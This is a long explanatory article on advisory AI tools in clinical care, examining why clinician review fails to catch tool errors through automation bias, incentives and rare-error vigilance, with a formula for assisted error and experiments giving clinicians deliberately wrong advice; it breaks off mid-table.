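# Advisory AI in clinical care: why a clinician's review is not enough to make it safe

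## Advisory tools and the assumption that a clinician will catch their errors

Advisory AI in clinical care is software that gives a clinician a recommendation, score, flag or draft and leaves the decision to the clinician. It is one type of clinical decision support (CDS), an older and broader category that covers any software that informs a clinical decision, including rule-based drug alerts without AI. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that two thirds of health care professionals in a recent American Medical Association study worked with AI in some form, and that many of them also wanted more oversight of it.

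Clinicians currently do much of that oversight. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a member of staff reviews the output and decides whether and how to use it. With a human on the loop, the software acts first and staff check afterwards, sometimes only in cases that meet a preset criterion. Advisory AI nominally has a human in the loop. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out in *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026) that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. The human-in-the-loop assumption is the belief that this review will reliably stop the tool's errors from reaching patients.

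### What the clinician sees and decides

A risk score condenses a patient's record into a number or a warning. A sepsis tool, for instance, uses vital signs and blood results to estimate the chance that the patient has or will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician sees the score, perhaps with the factors that raised it, and decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics. Hospitals often build their own scores for their emergency departments, and Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that many of these are unregulated.

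Some advisory tools mark up scans. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes one for head CT scans that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of acute bleeding. The radiologist or emergency doctor interprets the scan with the highlights and decides on a diagnosis and any urgent treatment. A doctor who doubts a highlight can check that part of the scan directly, but would find it harder to check a score built from forty variables.

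A language model that comments on a care plan does so after the clinician has written down a diagnosis, the drugs and the follow-up. It returns remarks in prose, such as that a test is missing, a dose looks high, or a guideline prefers another treatment. The clinician then decides whether to change the plan. This order has an advantage, since the clinician has formed a view before seeing the advice. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than an output deserves, and adds that the studies it covers did not test this directly.

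The fourth kind of tool drafts a note or summary, for example from a recording of the consultation. The clinician sees finished text and decides whether to sign, edit or discard it. The next clinician will treat the note as fact, so this decision is more than clerical. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that such drafts can contain invented content and leave things out. Omissions are harder to catch, because nothing on the page points to them and the reviewer has to remember what the patient said. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, points out that clinicians who rely on automatic scribes may remember fewer details than if they had written the note themselves.

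### A chain of six conditions

In all these uses the clinician becomes what AHRQ calls the "final filter". Medical Protection (2025), an organisation that supports doctors and dentists facing claims and complaints, describes the logic as straightforward: the software produces an output, and a clinician brings professional judgement to it before signing it off. The belief looks like a single claim. In fact a review stops an error only if six things hold at once:

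1. The clinician looks at the output.
2. The clinician has information that is independent of the output.
3. The clinician has time to compare the two.
4. The clinician can recognise the error.
5. The clinician has the authority to override the output.
6. The clinician bears no penalty for overriding it.

In an example from Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), a discharge-planning algorithm concludes that a patient can go home and have physiotherapy there. The patient cannot walk even on level ground, and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and up to the bedroom. If the medical record has no information about the stairs, the recommendation is reasonable given the algorithm's data but wrong for this patient.

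If a discharge form arrives already filled in and a busy doctor clicks through it, nobody has checked the recommendation. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that over-reliance is more pronounced where an interface encourages acceptance by default, which designers can change. A doctor who reads the recommendation but knows only what is in the record will probably reach the same conclusion as the algorithm for the same reasons, so their agreement adds no safety. The remedy is to ask the patient about their situation at home, which takes time. Janhonen and colleagues argue that some recommendations are so complex that nobody could assess the factors behind them within a reasonable clinical time frame. In their view, a tool that makes such recommendations has begun to replace the clinician's decision, even if the vendor calls it decision support.

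A doctor can miss an error even with all the relevant facts available. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, cite studies in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect called "looking but not seeing". The doctor has heard about the stairs but does not connect them with the patient's legs. A junior doctor may also see the problem but have no power to keep the patient in hospital. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that a nominal human checkpoint of this sort can satisfy the procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence much the same. A doctor who does have the power, but must defend every extra day to a manager, may not challenge the tool in the next doubtful case.

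The check fails if any one of its six links fails. As an invented example, if each link held 95 times in 100 and failed independently, all six would hold about 74 times in 100. Real links probably do not fail independently. A crowded night shift leaves clinicians less time, dulls their attention and makes them less willing to argue with a senior colleague, so failures are likely to cluster in the same hours and on the same wards.

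### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen give a shorter list of conditions in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises the four as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene.

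To catch a tool's errors, a clinician needs to know the tool's weaknesses as well as medicine. A radiologist may be excellent at reading scans and still not know that a particular tool does badly on images from an older scanner. The clinician also needs time, which Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, restates as "cognitive space". A doctor with five free minutes and four other patients on their mind has the minutes but not the cognitive space. Finally, the clinician needs both the authority to disagree with the tool and the ability to intervene, so that disagreeing changes what happens. They may have the authority but be unable to intervene because the order has already gone through or the ward has no working procedure without the tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly calls for clinicians to be able to proceed safely while the system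 is unavailable.

Van de Sande and colleagues want institutions to build these conditions into every stage from procurement to decommissioning, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance. Institutions have to do this because clinicians cannot create time or authority by trying harder. Without these conditions, Gaube and colleagues write, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

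The summary of the four conditions does not mention the sixth link in the chain, a penalty for overriding the tool. A clinician may meet all four conditions and still face that penalty.

### The flagged thyroid nodule

Toro-Tobon and colleagues open with a case in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The doctor has seen the tool's output, has the images as independent information, and may override the flag. The doctor must still decide whether to act on the flag, and either choice can turn out badly.

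| | The nodule is benign | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor accepts the flag** | The patient undergoes unnecessary and possibly harmful care | The patient gets a diagnosis that the doctor alone would have missed |
| **Doctor overrides the flag** | The patient avoids a needless biopsy; the doctor must document, reassure and justify | The patient's diagnosis and treatment come late; the doctor faces liability for the delay |

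The doctor cannot know which column applies, which is why a biopsy is done. But whichever applies, overriding the flag immediately makes more work for the doctor, and it carries a legal risk if the override is wrong. Accepting the flag does the patient some harm when the flag is wrong but, on this account, has little consequence for the doctor. An unsure doctor therefore has a reason unrelated to the nodule to accept the flag. Whether courts would treat the two choices so differently is a question of liability law.

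Disagreement is also the situation that matters most, because the tool changes little when it and the doctor agree. Its benefits and harms arise mainly when they differ, and the doctor then has to judge the tool's reliability as well as the patient's neck. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) treat such disagreement as a problem in its own right in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*.

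From the case, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the "clinician in the loop", an idea borrowed from engineering, shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. It asks people already at the limits of their time and attention to supervise opaque algorithms and fit each output to the patient's clinical, cultural and moral circumstances. They conclude that the arrangement is not a reliable failsafe. According to The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II similarly holds that current regulatory oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to use each recommendation safely. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, go further and call the arrangement more symbolic reassurance than protection. One of their reasons is scale, which the thyroid case does not illustrate. If a tool slightly underestimates risk for one group of patients,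 each output may look plausible, so a clinician reviewing one patient at a time would see no sign of the error.

The nodule example shows that the incentives can favor the wrong decision, but it includes no error rates. The amount of harm depends on how often the tool is right when it and the doctor disagree. If it were right in nine of ten disagreements, a doctor who deferred to it would usually be serving the patient.

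### Automation bias, and errors in both directions

Even a reviewer with no penalty to fear may show automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. Researchers define it more exactly as the use of automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of error.

A clinician who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

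An error of omission means failing to act because the tool gave no prompt. For example, a doctor might prescribe a medicine that is dangerous for the patient, assuming it is safe because the prescribing software shows no alert. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that the bias is reportedly strongest when a system marks a case as normal. When an alert is missing, the clinician also has no output to review.

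Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which a clinician ignores or overrides correct advice. In a simulated prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues, medical students overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios and so prescribed a drug that the patient should not have had. Any attempt to make clinicians more sceptical of a tool risks causing more of these errors.

These ideas came to medicine from aviation. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials, fly scenarios with built-in opportunities for errors of omission and commission. In a related experiment, Skitka's group put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who relied on their instruments alone, according to Aviation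 Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Experience and regulation have not removed the problem. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, recall Asiana Airlines Flight 214, whose pilots in 2013 trusted an automatic throttle to hold their speed, did not realise they had misconfigured it, and let the aircraft become too slow to stay in the air. They consider medicine's position harder because pilots may use an automatic landing system only within certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and it is not yet known whether engineers can give generative AI comparable limits.

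A related term, automation complacency, means poor monitoring of a system that usually works. AHRQ notes that complacency grows as a tool becomes more reliable, leaving reviewers less prepared for the errors it still makes. Improving a tool therefore does not automatically improve the combined performance of the tool and its reviewer.

### What speaks for the clinician's review

A clinician's review is still useful because, as long as records are incomplete, someone has to supply the facts that the tool lacks. A nurse who has spoken to the family may know, for example, that the patient has to climb stairs at home. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes a system for prostate MRI that lets radiologists confirm, modify or reject its assessment, based partly on patient information that the algorithm never receives.

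Clinicians also correct many errors. In the electrocardiogram study, they accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases but not in the other three quarters. Without review, all of those wrong diagnoses would have stood. Janhonen and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both patients' care and their outcomes. These gains may have come from clinicians following good advice, with little need to catch bad advice, so they are weaker evidence for the assumption than they first appear. They do show that a clinician with a tool can do better than a clinician without one.

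So the dispute is mostly about how reliably clinicians catch a tool's errors. A review that stops three in four wrong readings is a real safeguard, and a hospital would be foolish to remove it. But a developer who assumes that review stops every wrong reading will release a tool that makes more errors than is safe for patients.

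## When a second reader reduces error and when it adds it

An advisory tool acts as a second reader, and whether it reduces the clinician's errors depends on what happens when the two disagree. Let *c* be the clinician's error rate without the tool, *m* the tool's error rate, and *s* the rate of shared errors, the cases that both get wrong. When only the tool is wrong, the clinician adopts its answer in a fraction *a* of those cases, the mis-adoption rate. When only the clinician is wrong, the advice corrects the clinician in a fraction *r* of those cases, the rescue rate.

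The error rate of the assisted clinician follows by counting. Start with c. The tool alone is wrong in m − s of all cases, so mis-adoption adds a(m − s). The clinician alone is wrong in c − s of all cases, so rescue removes r(c − s). If shared errors persist, and cases that both get right stay right, then:

assisted error = c + a(m − s) − r(c − s)

The tool helps only when r(c − s) is larger than a(m − s). A developer who publishes the tool's accuracy has supplied only m.

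*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives illustrative figures that fit it. In 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the tool in 60, and both in 15. The clinician's error rate, c, is therefore 9.5% and the tool's, m, is 7.5%, so the tool is more accurate. The values of r and a in the table are invented for illustration.

| Who is wrong before the advice | Cases in 1,000 | Wrong after the advice, r = 0.5 and a = 0.4 | Wrong after the advice, r = 0.3 and a = 0.6 |
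|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 845 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the tool | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Only the clinician | 80 | 40 | 56 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Clinician's errors** | **95 without the tool** | **79** | **107** |

When r is 0.5 and a is 0.4, assisted error is 7.9%, compared with 9.5% without the tool. When r is 0.3 and a is 0.6, assisted error is 10.7%, so the clinician does worse with the tool than without it, even though the tool is right more often than the clinician.

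A clinician who ignored the tool would make 95 errors, and one who always followed it would make 75, the same as the tool alone. One who followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong would make between 75 and 95. To make fewer than 75, the clinician has to follow good advice a good deal more often than bad. For example, a clinician who followed bad advice 40% of the time (a = 0.4) would have to follow good advice more than 55% of the time (r > 0.55).

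Both assumptions behind the formula are simplifications. When a clinician and a tool give different wrong answers, the disagreement may prompt a closer look that corrects some of these errors. A tool that is right can also make a clinician who was right start to doubt, for instance by listing many alternatives alongside the correct diagnosis.

### Errors that both readers make

If the clinician's and the tool's errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). In the example, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice as many. Handling disagreements better cannot remove these errors, because neither the clinician nor the tool has the correct answer.

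Above that floor, the harm from shared errors depends on how well the clinician uses the tool. With c and m held fixed, each additional shared error removes one case in which the tool could have corrected the clinician and one in which it could have misled them, so it adds r − a errors on average. In the example, the overlap adds less than one error per 1,000 cases compared with independence when r is 0.5 and a is 0.4, and about six when r is 0.9 and a is 0.1.

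Engineers met this problem in N-version programming, which tries to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program, running the versions in parallel, and taking the majority answer. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million more.

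Six of the programs never failed, and all succeeded in more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. The instructors had told the students not to discuss the project, and the common faults turned up in programs from both universities. The students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to do this is to check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those two cases. The mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all of those 37 tests.

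However, the same misconception does not always produce the same failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight tests made more than one of the programs fail. Amoei and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. Clinicians and language models both show anchoring, the habit of fixing on a first impression, but they may do so with different patients. A hospital has to count cases to find out whether they do.

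Knight and Leveson used short programs and cautioned that their result might not extend to others. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. The experiment is at best an analogy for a doctor and a language model, which differ from each other far more than two students' programs do.

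The medical evidence that Amoei and colleagues cite is mixed on whether AI and clinicians make the same errors. In screening mammography, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. A language model that learned from clinicians' writing may also have absorbed the mental shortcuts that mislead them. But when researchers compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written patient cases, the models' errors differed more from the physicians' errors than from one another's.

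Two readers can also give more similar answers once they interact. In a later analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, also cited by Amoei and colleagues, a model reproduced all of the clinician's listed diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A tool that comments on a finished care plan may therefore just echo the clinician.

### The paired-error audit

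Two tools can have the same overall accuracy, say 90%, and still differ in how much they help: one may repeat the clinicians' own mistakes, while the other is right where they go wrong. To tell such tools apart, Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital run a paired-error audit before it adopts a tool:

1. Evaluators record the unaided clinician's diagnosis and plan before anyone reveals the tool's output.
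2. They run a fixed version of the tool on the same information.
3. They score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance.
4. They sort each case into one of four cells: shared success, tool-only error, clinician-only error or shared error.

The hospital sets its limits beforehand. The tool must be accurate enough and share few failures with the clinicians, the harm from errors that only the tool makes must stay manageable, and clinicians must keep their independent judgement. If the shared failures are concentrated in one group of patients, the hospital can use the tool only for other patients.

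Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool whose shared-error rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. In their example, the limit is about 0.86% of cases. Shared errors are so rare that this limit is hard to test. If errors were independent, about seven in 1,000 cases would be expected to have one, and chance alone can easily turn seven into four or eleven. In a 1,000-case audit, a hospital would have to see two or fewer to be confident that the true rate is below the limit. Even a clinician and tool whose errors are fully independent would therefore pass only 3% of audits that size, and only 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. When the result is inconclusive, the hospital must judge more cases or restrict the tool.

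Similarly, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require, testing cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases for one tool, so this limit on overlap looks impractical for a single site. The audit would still be worth running on 1,000 cases. The formula depends mostly on the numbers of clinician-only and tool-only errors, which are 80 and 60 in the example, and a hospital can estimate those reasonably well.

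An audit of separate answers cannot measure a or r, because the clinician has not yet seen any advice. Experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice measure a directly. Amoei and colleagues want sites to repeat the audit with clinicians using the tool. Their audit proposal is so far conceptual, and they know of no published results that give the four cells for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

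### Why a more accurate tool can be harder to supervise

The formula holds a fixed, but clinicians may change how they check as the tool improves. Suppose a developer cuts the tool-only errors from 60 to 30 in 1,000, and clinicians respond by checking less, so that a rises from 0.4 to 0.8. They then adopt 24 wrong answers in 1,000, as many as before.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, explains why a sensible reviewer might do this. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. A further minute is worth spending only while the remaining risk is high enough, so the reviewer stops at the same remaining risk however many errors the tool made to begin with. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and loses 600 minutes if missed. The stopping point is 5 / (600 − 10),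 or about 0.85%. Whether the tool errs in 10% of its outputs or 2%, errors reach the next person in about 0.85% of them, so the better tool saves checking time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work. Once the tool errs in fewer than 0.85% of outputs, checking is no longer worth the time.

Lijo's reviewer weighs all the harm a missed error would cause. In medicine most of that harm falls on the patient, so a clinician who weighed only their own time and liability would stop checking sooner. A reviewer who overestimates the tool's accuracy also stops too soon. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked drafts against company filings. When the reviewers were told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they were given the true rate. This is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

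In *Queue & AI* (2026), another mathematical model, a crowded clinic makes matters worse. As the queue grows, the reviewer has less attention to spare, and the risk level below which it is optimal not to check at all rises.

*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the same problem from the employer's side. If a hospital paid reviewers a bonus for each error they caught, a reviewer checking a tool that errs in 5% of outputs would find one error in every 20. At an error rate of 0.5%, finding one would take 200 outputs, so the bonus would have to be ten times as large to justify the same effort per output. According to the summary, professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

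There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, others had one that was right about 75% of the time, and all knew how accurate theirs was. Those with the less accurate AI spent longer on each application and judged the applicants more accurately. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point score that included the recruiter's confidence, but not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with either AI did better on average than those with none, and those with a perfect AI did best. The study is a decent reason to doubt that a more accurate AI improves joint decisions by as much as its own accuracy improves, though it is weak grounds for buying a less accurate one.

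The rescue rate, r, may change as well. If r rose from 0.5 to 0.8 while a doubled and tool-only errors halved, assisted error in the worked example would fall from 7.9% to 5.5%. Clinicians would harm fewer patients even though they would catch a smaller share of the tool's errors.

### What vigilance research shows, and what it leaves to inference

Incentives aside, psychologists have found that people miss rare events even when they are trying to pay attention. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, had participants monitor a simulated aviation display for failures while flying by hand. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the highly reliable system. Participants who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*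 describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Rare targets are also hard to find in pictures. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having people search in pairs did not improve detection. Of the seven remedies researchers tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, and these also increased false alarms.

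Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same effect among specialists at work. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The researchers acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but they argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic.

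*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, possibly because its task was fairly easy. People also don't always become careless when a system can correct their mistakes. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) found that tennis umpires' initial calls became no less accurate, and may have improved slightly, once Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system, could correct them.

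These studies concern rare machine failures or rare objects in images. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) infers that clinicians will also miss a larger share of a tool's errors as the tool becomes more accurate, because the remaining errors are rarer and inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. This is plausible, but the tasks differ. A mammographer knows roughly what a cancer looks like, whereas an error in a care plan may be a missing test or a dose that is wrong only for that patient, which is probably harder to spot. On the other hand, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Written advice also stays on the screen. None of these studies varied the accuracy of a clinical tool and counted how many of its errors clinicians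 caught.

### Severity, and the harm of overriding a better tool

The formula counts a missed heart attack and a redundant blood test as one error each. A hospital can correct this by weighting the errors in each cell by the harm they do. If each tool-only error does three times as much harm as each clinician-only error, then in the table's favourable case, where r is 0.5 and a is 0.4, mis-adoption adds 24 errors with a weight of three, or 72 units of harm, while rescue removes 40 errors with a weight of one, or 40 units. Errors fall from 95 to 79 in 1,000, but total harm rises by 32 units.

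Reversing the weights makes the tool look much better than its error count suggests. Amoei and colleagues therefore want a separate, stricter limit on shared errors in cases of serious harm. This limit makes the sample-size problem worse, because an outcome that affects 1% of patients will appear about ten times in a 1,000-case audit.

A fair comparison also counts the clinicians' errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers build AI to overcome the imperfections of human experts, then have those same experts oversee it. In the favourable case, clinicians reject the tool's wrong answer in 36 of the 60 cases where their own answer was right, but stick to their own wrong answer in 40 cases where the tool was right. In total, they make 79 errors, while the tool alone would have made 75.

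People tend to underuse good advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than its reliability warrants. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that they underrate good automation because they expect it to be flawless. A clinician who underuses good advice can still miss rare errors, accepting a mistake that looks ordinary but rejecting a correct diagnosis that is surprising.

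The comparison of 79 with 75 still unfairly favors the tool in one respect. The audit gives the clinician and the tool the same information, so it leaves out anything the clinician would have learned from the patient, such as whether there are stairs at home. When the record holds everything relevant and the tool is clearly more accurate, the objection is sound, and the hospital should count harmful overrides as well as harmful acceptances.

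General warnings about the tool could increase error if they lead clinicians to rely on it too little. Under the formula, if a fell from 0.4 to 0.2 and r from 0.5 to 0.3, clinicians would adopt 12 fewer wrong recommendations per 1,000 cases but correct 16 fewer of their own errors, and assisted error would rise from 7.9% to 8.3%.

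## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

The mis-adoption rate, *a*, is hard to measure on a working ward because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. A missed cancer may take years to be discovered, and if the doctor followed the tool, the record shows only that the two agreed. Wrong advice can also be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. At that rate, a hospital would have to check about 4,400 readings to find 100 errors.

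Researchers avoid both problems by supplying the wrong advice themselves. They pick cases with known answers, prepare correct advice for some and wrong advice for others, and record what the clinicians decide. In stronger designs, they randomize whether a clinician gets correct or wrong advice on a given case, so an unusually hard case is unlikely to distort the comparison.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

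Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial aimed to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias, according to its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

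Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. Half of the physicians could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and everyone could also use conventional reference sources. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, based on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

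Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

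These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors, so they understate the loss on those three. If physicians in the flawed group did as well on their three sound cases as the other group did overall, their first-choice accuracy on the flawed cases was about 62%, a drop of 29 points. Their diagnostic reasoning score on those cases was also about 62%, a drop of 23 points. If the planted errors also made physicians doubt the sound advice, some of the loss occurred on the sound cases, and these estimates overstate the drop on the flawed ones.

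The trial had no group that worked without advice, so it is hard to say how much harm the wrong advice did. The 29-point gap reflects both physicians whom the errors misled and physicians who would have been wrong anyway but whom good advice would have helped. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 23 points if physicians working alone would have been right in 85% of these cases, but by only about 13 points if they would have been right in 75%.

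The trial also had no untrained group. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect, but not whether training reduced it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.

### Wrong ratings from a simulated mammography tool

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already found larger drops among specialists. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image they showed a rating that they had chosen themselves but attributed to an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

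Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for the most experienced, 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

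The inexperienced radiologists were especially easy to sway when the system suggested a more suspicious category than the true one. The researchers' measure of its influence in these cases averaged 4.0 for them, 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. Choosing too suspicious a category can lead to further tests or a biopsy for a healthy woman.

This experiment also had no readings without advice, so its gaps of 37 to 60 points again combine the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones. Help alone could hardly explain the gaps, because inexperienced radiologists working alone would then have to rate only one mammogram in five correctly.

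### Mistakes that real tools made

Errors invented by researchers may be unrealistic, so other experiments collect mistakes that a real tool has made and show those to clinicians.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then interpreted them again six weeks later with a commercial tool that outlines suspicious areas and scores them. The team chose the mammograms so that the tool was wrong on 28, missing the cancer in 14 and flagging something harmless in the other 14.

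When the tool missed a cancer, readers were more likely to miss it too. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) on these images fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with the tool. These misses are errors of omission, and because the same readers had already read the same images alone, the whole 32-point drop counts as harm. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations on these images, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. When the tool wrongly flagged normal mammograms, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. In one normal mammogram, the tool marked three areas but gave each a suspicion score of 35% or less, and the number of readers who wrongly marked the image fell from six to two, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

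The largest of these experiments involved 223 clinicians, nurses as well as doctors. Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, had them judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated, meaning softened by too much moisture. The participants first worked alone, then made a total of 1,338 decisions with recommendations based on a neural network, some correct and some not. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking et al.), an earlier paper on this set-up, reports that the researchers told participants to expect recommendations but not that some could be wrong.

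The odds of a right decision were ten times as high when the recommendation was correct. For example, a nurse who was right half the time after wrong recommendations would be right about 91% of the time after correct ones. No characteristic of the clinicians had nearly as large an effect. Performing well without the tool multiplied the odds by 2.4 and long experience by 1.9, while stated trust in AI made no significant difference. Overall, the participants did not do clearly better or worse with the tool than without it, as the formula predicts when rescues and mis-adoptions roughly cancel out.

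### Measured values for mis-adoption and rescue

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer of a language model called CORA with the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. Because they answered before seeing CORA's answer, *a* and *r* can be measured directly. The researchers planted no errors, so the mistakes were the model's own.

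Their counts are enough to fill in the table of paired errors from the previous section with real data.

| Who was wrong before the advice | Decisions | Physician wrong after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 473 | 6 |
| Only the tool | 48 | 17 |
| Only the physician | 171 | 61 |
| Both | 44 | 44 |
| **All decisions** | **736** | **128, compared with 215 before** |

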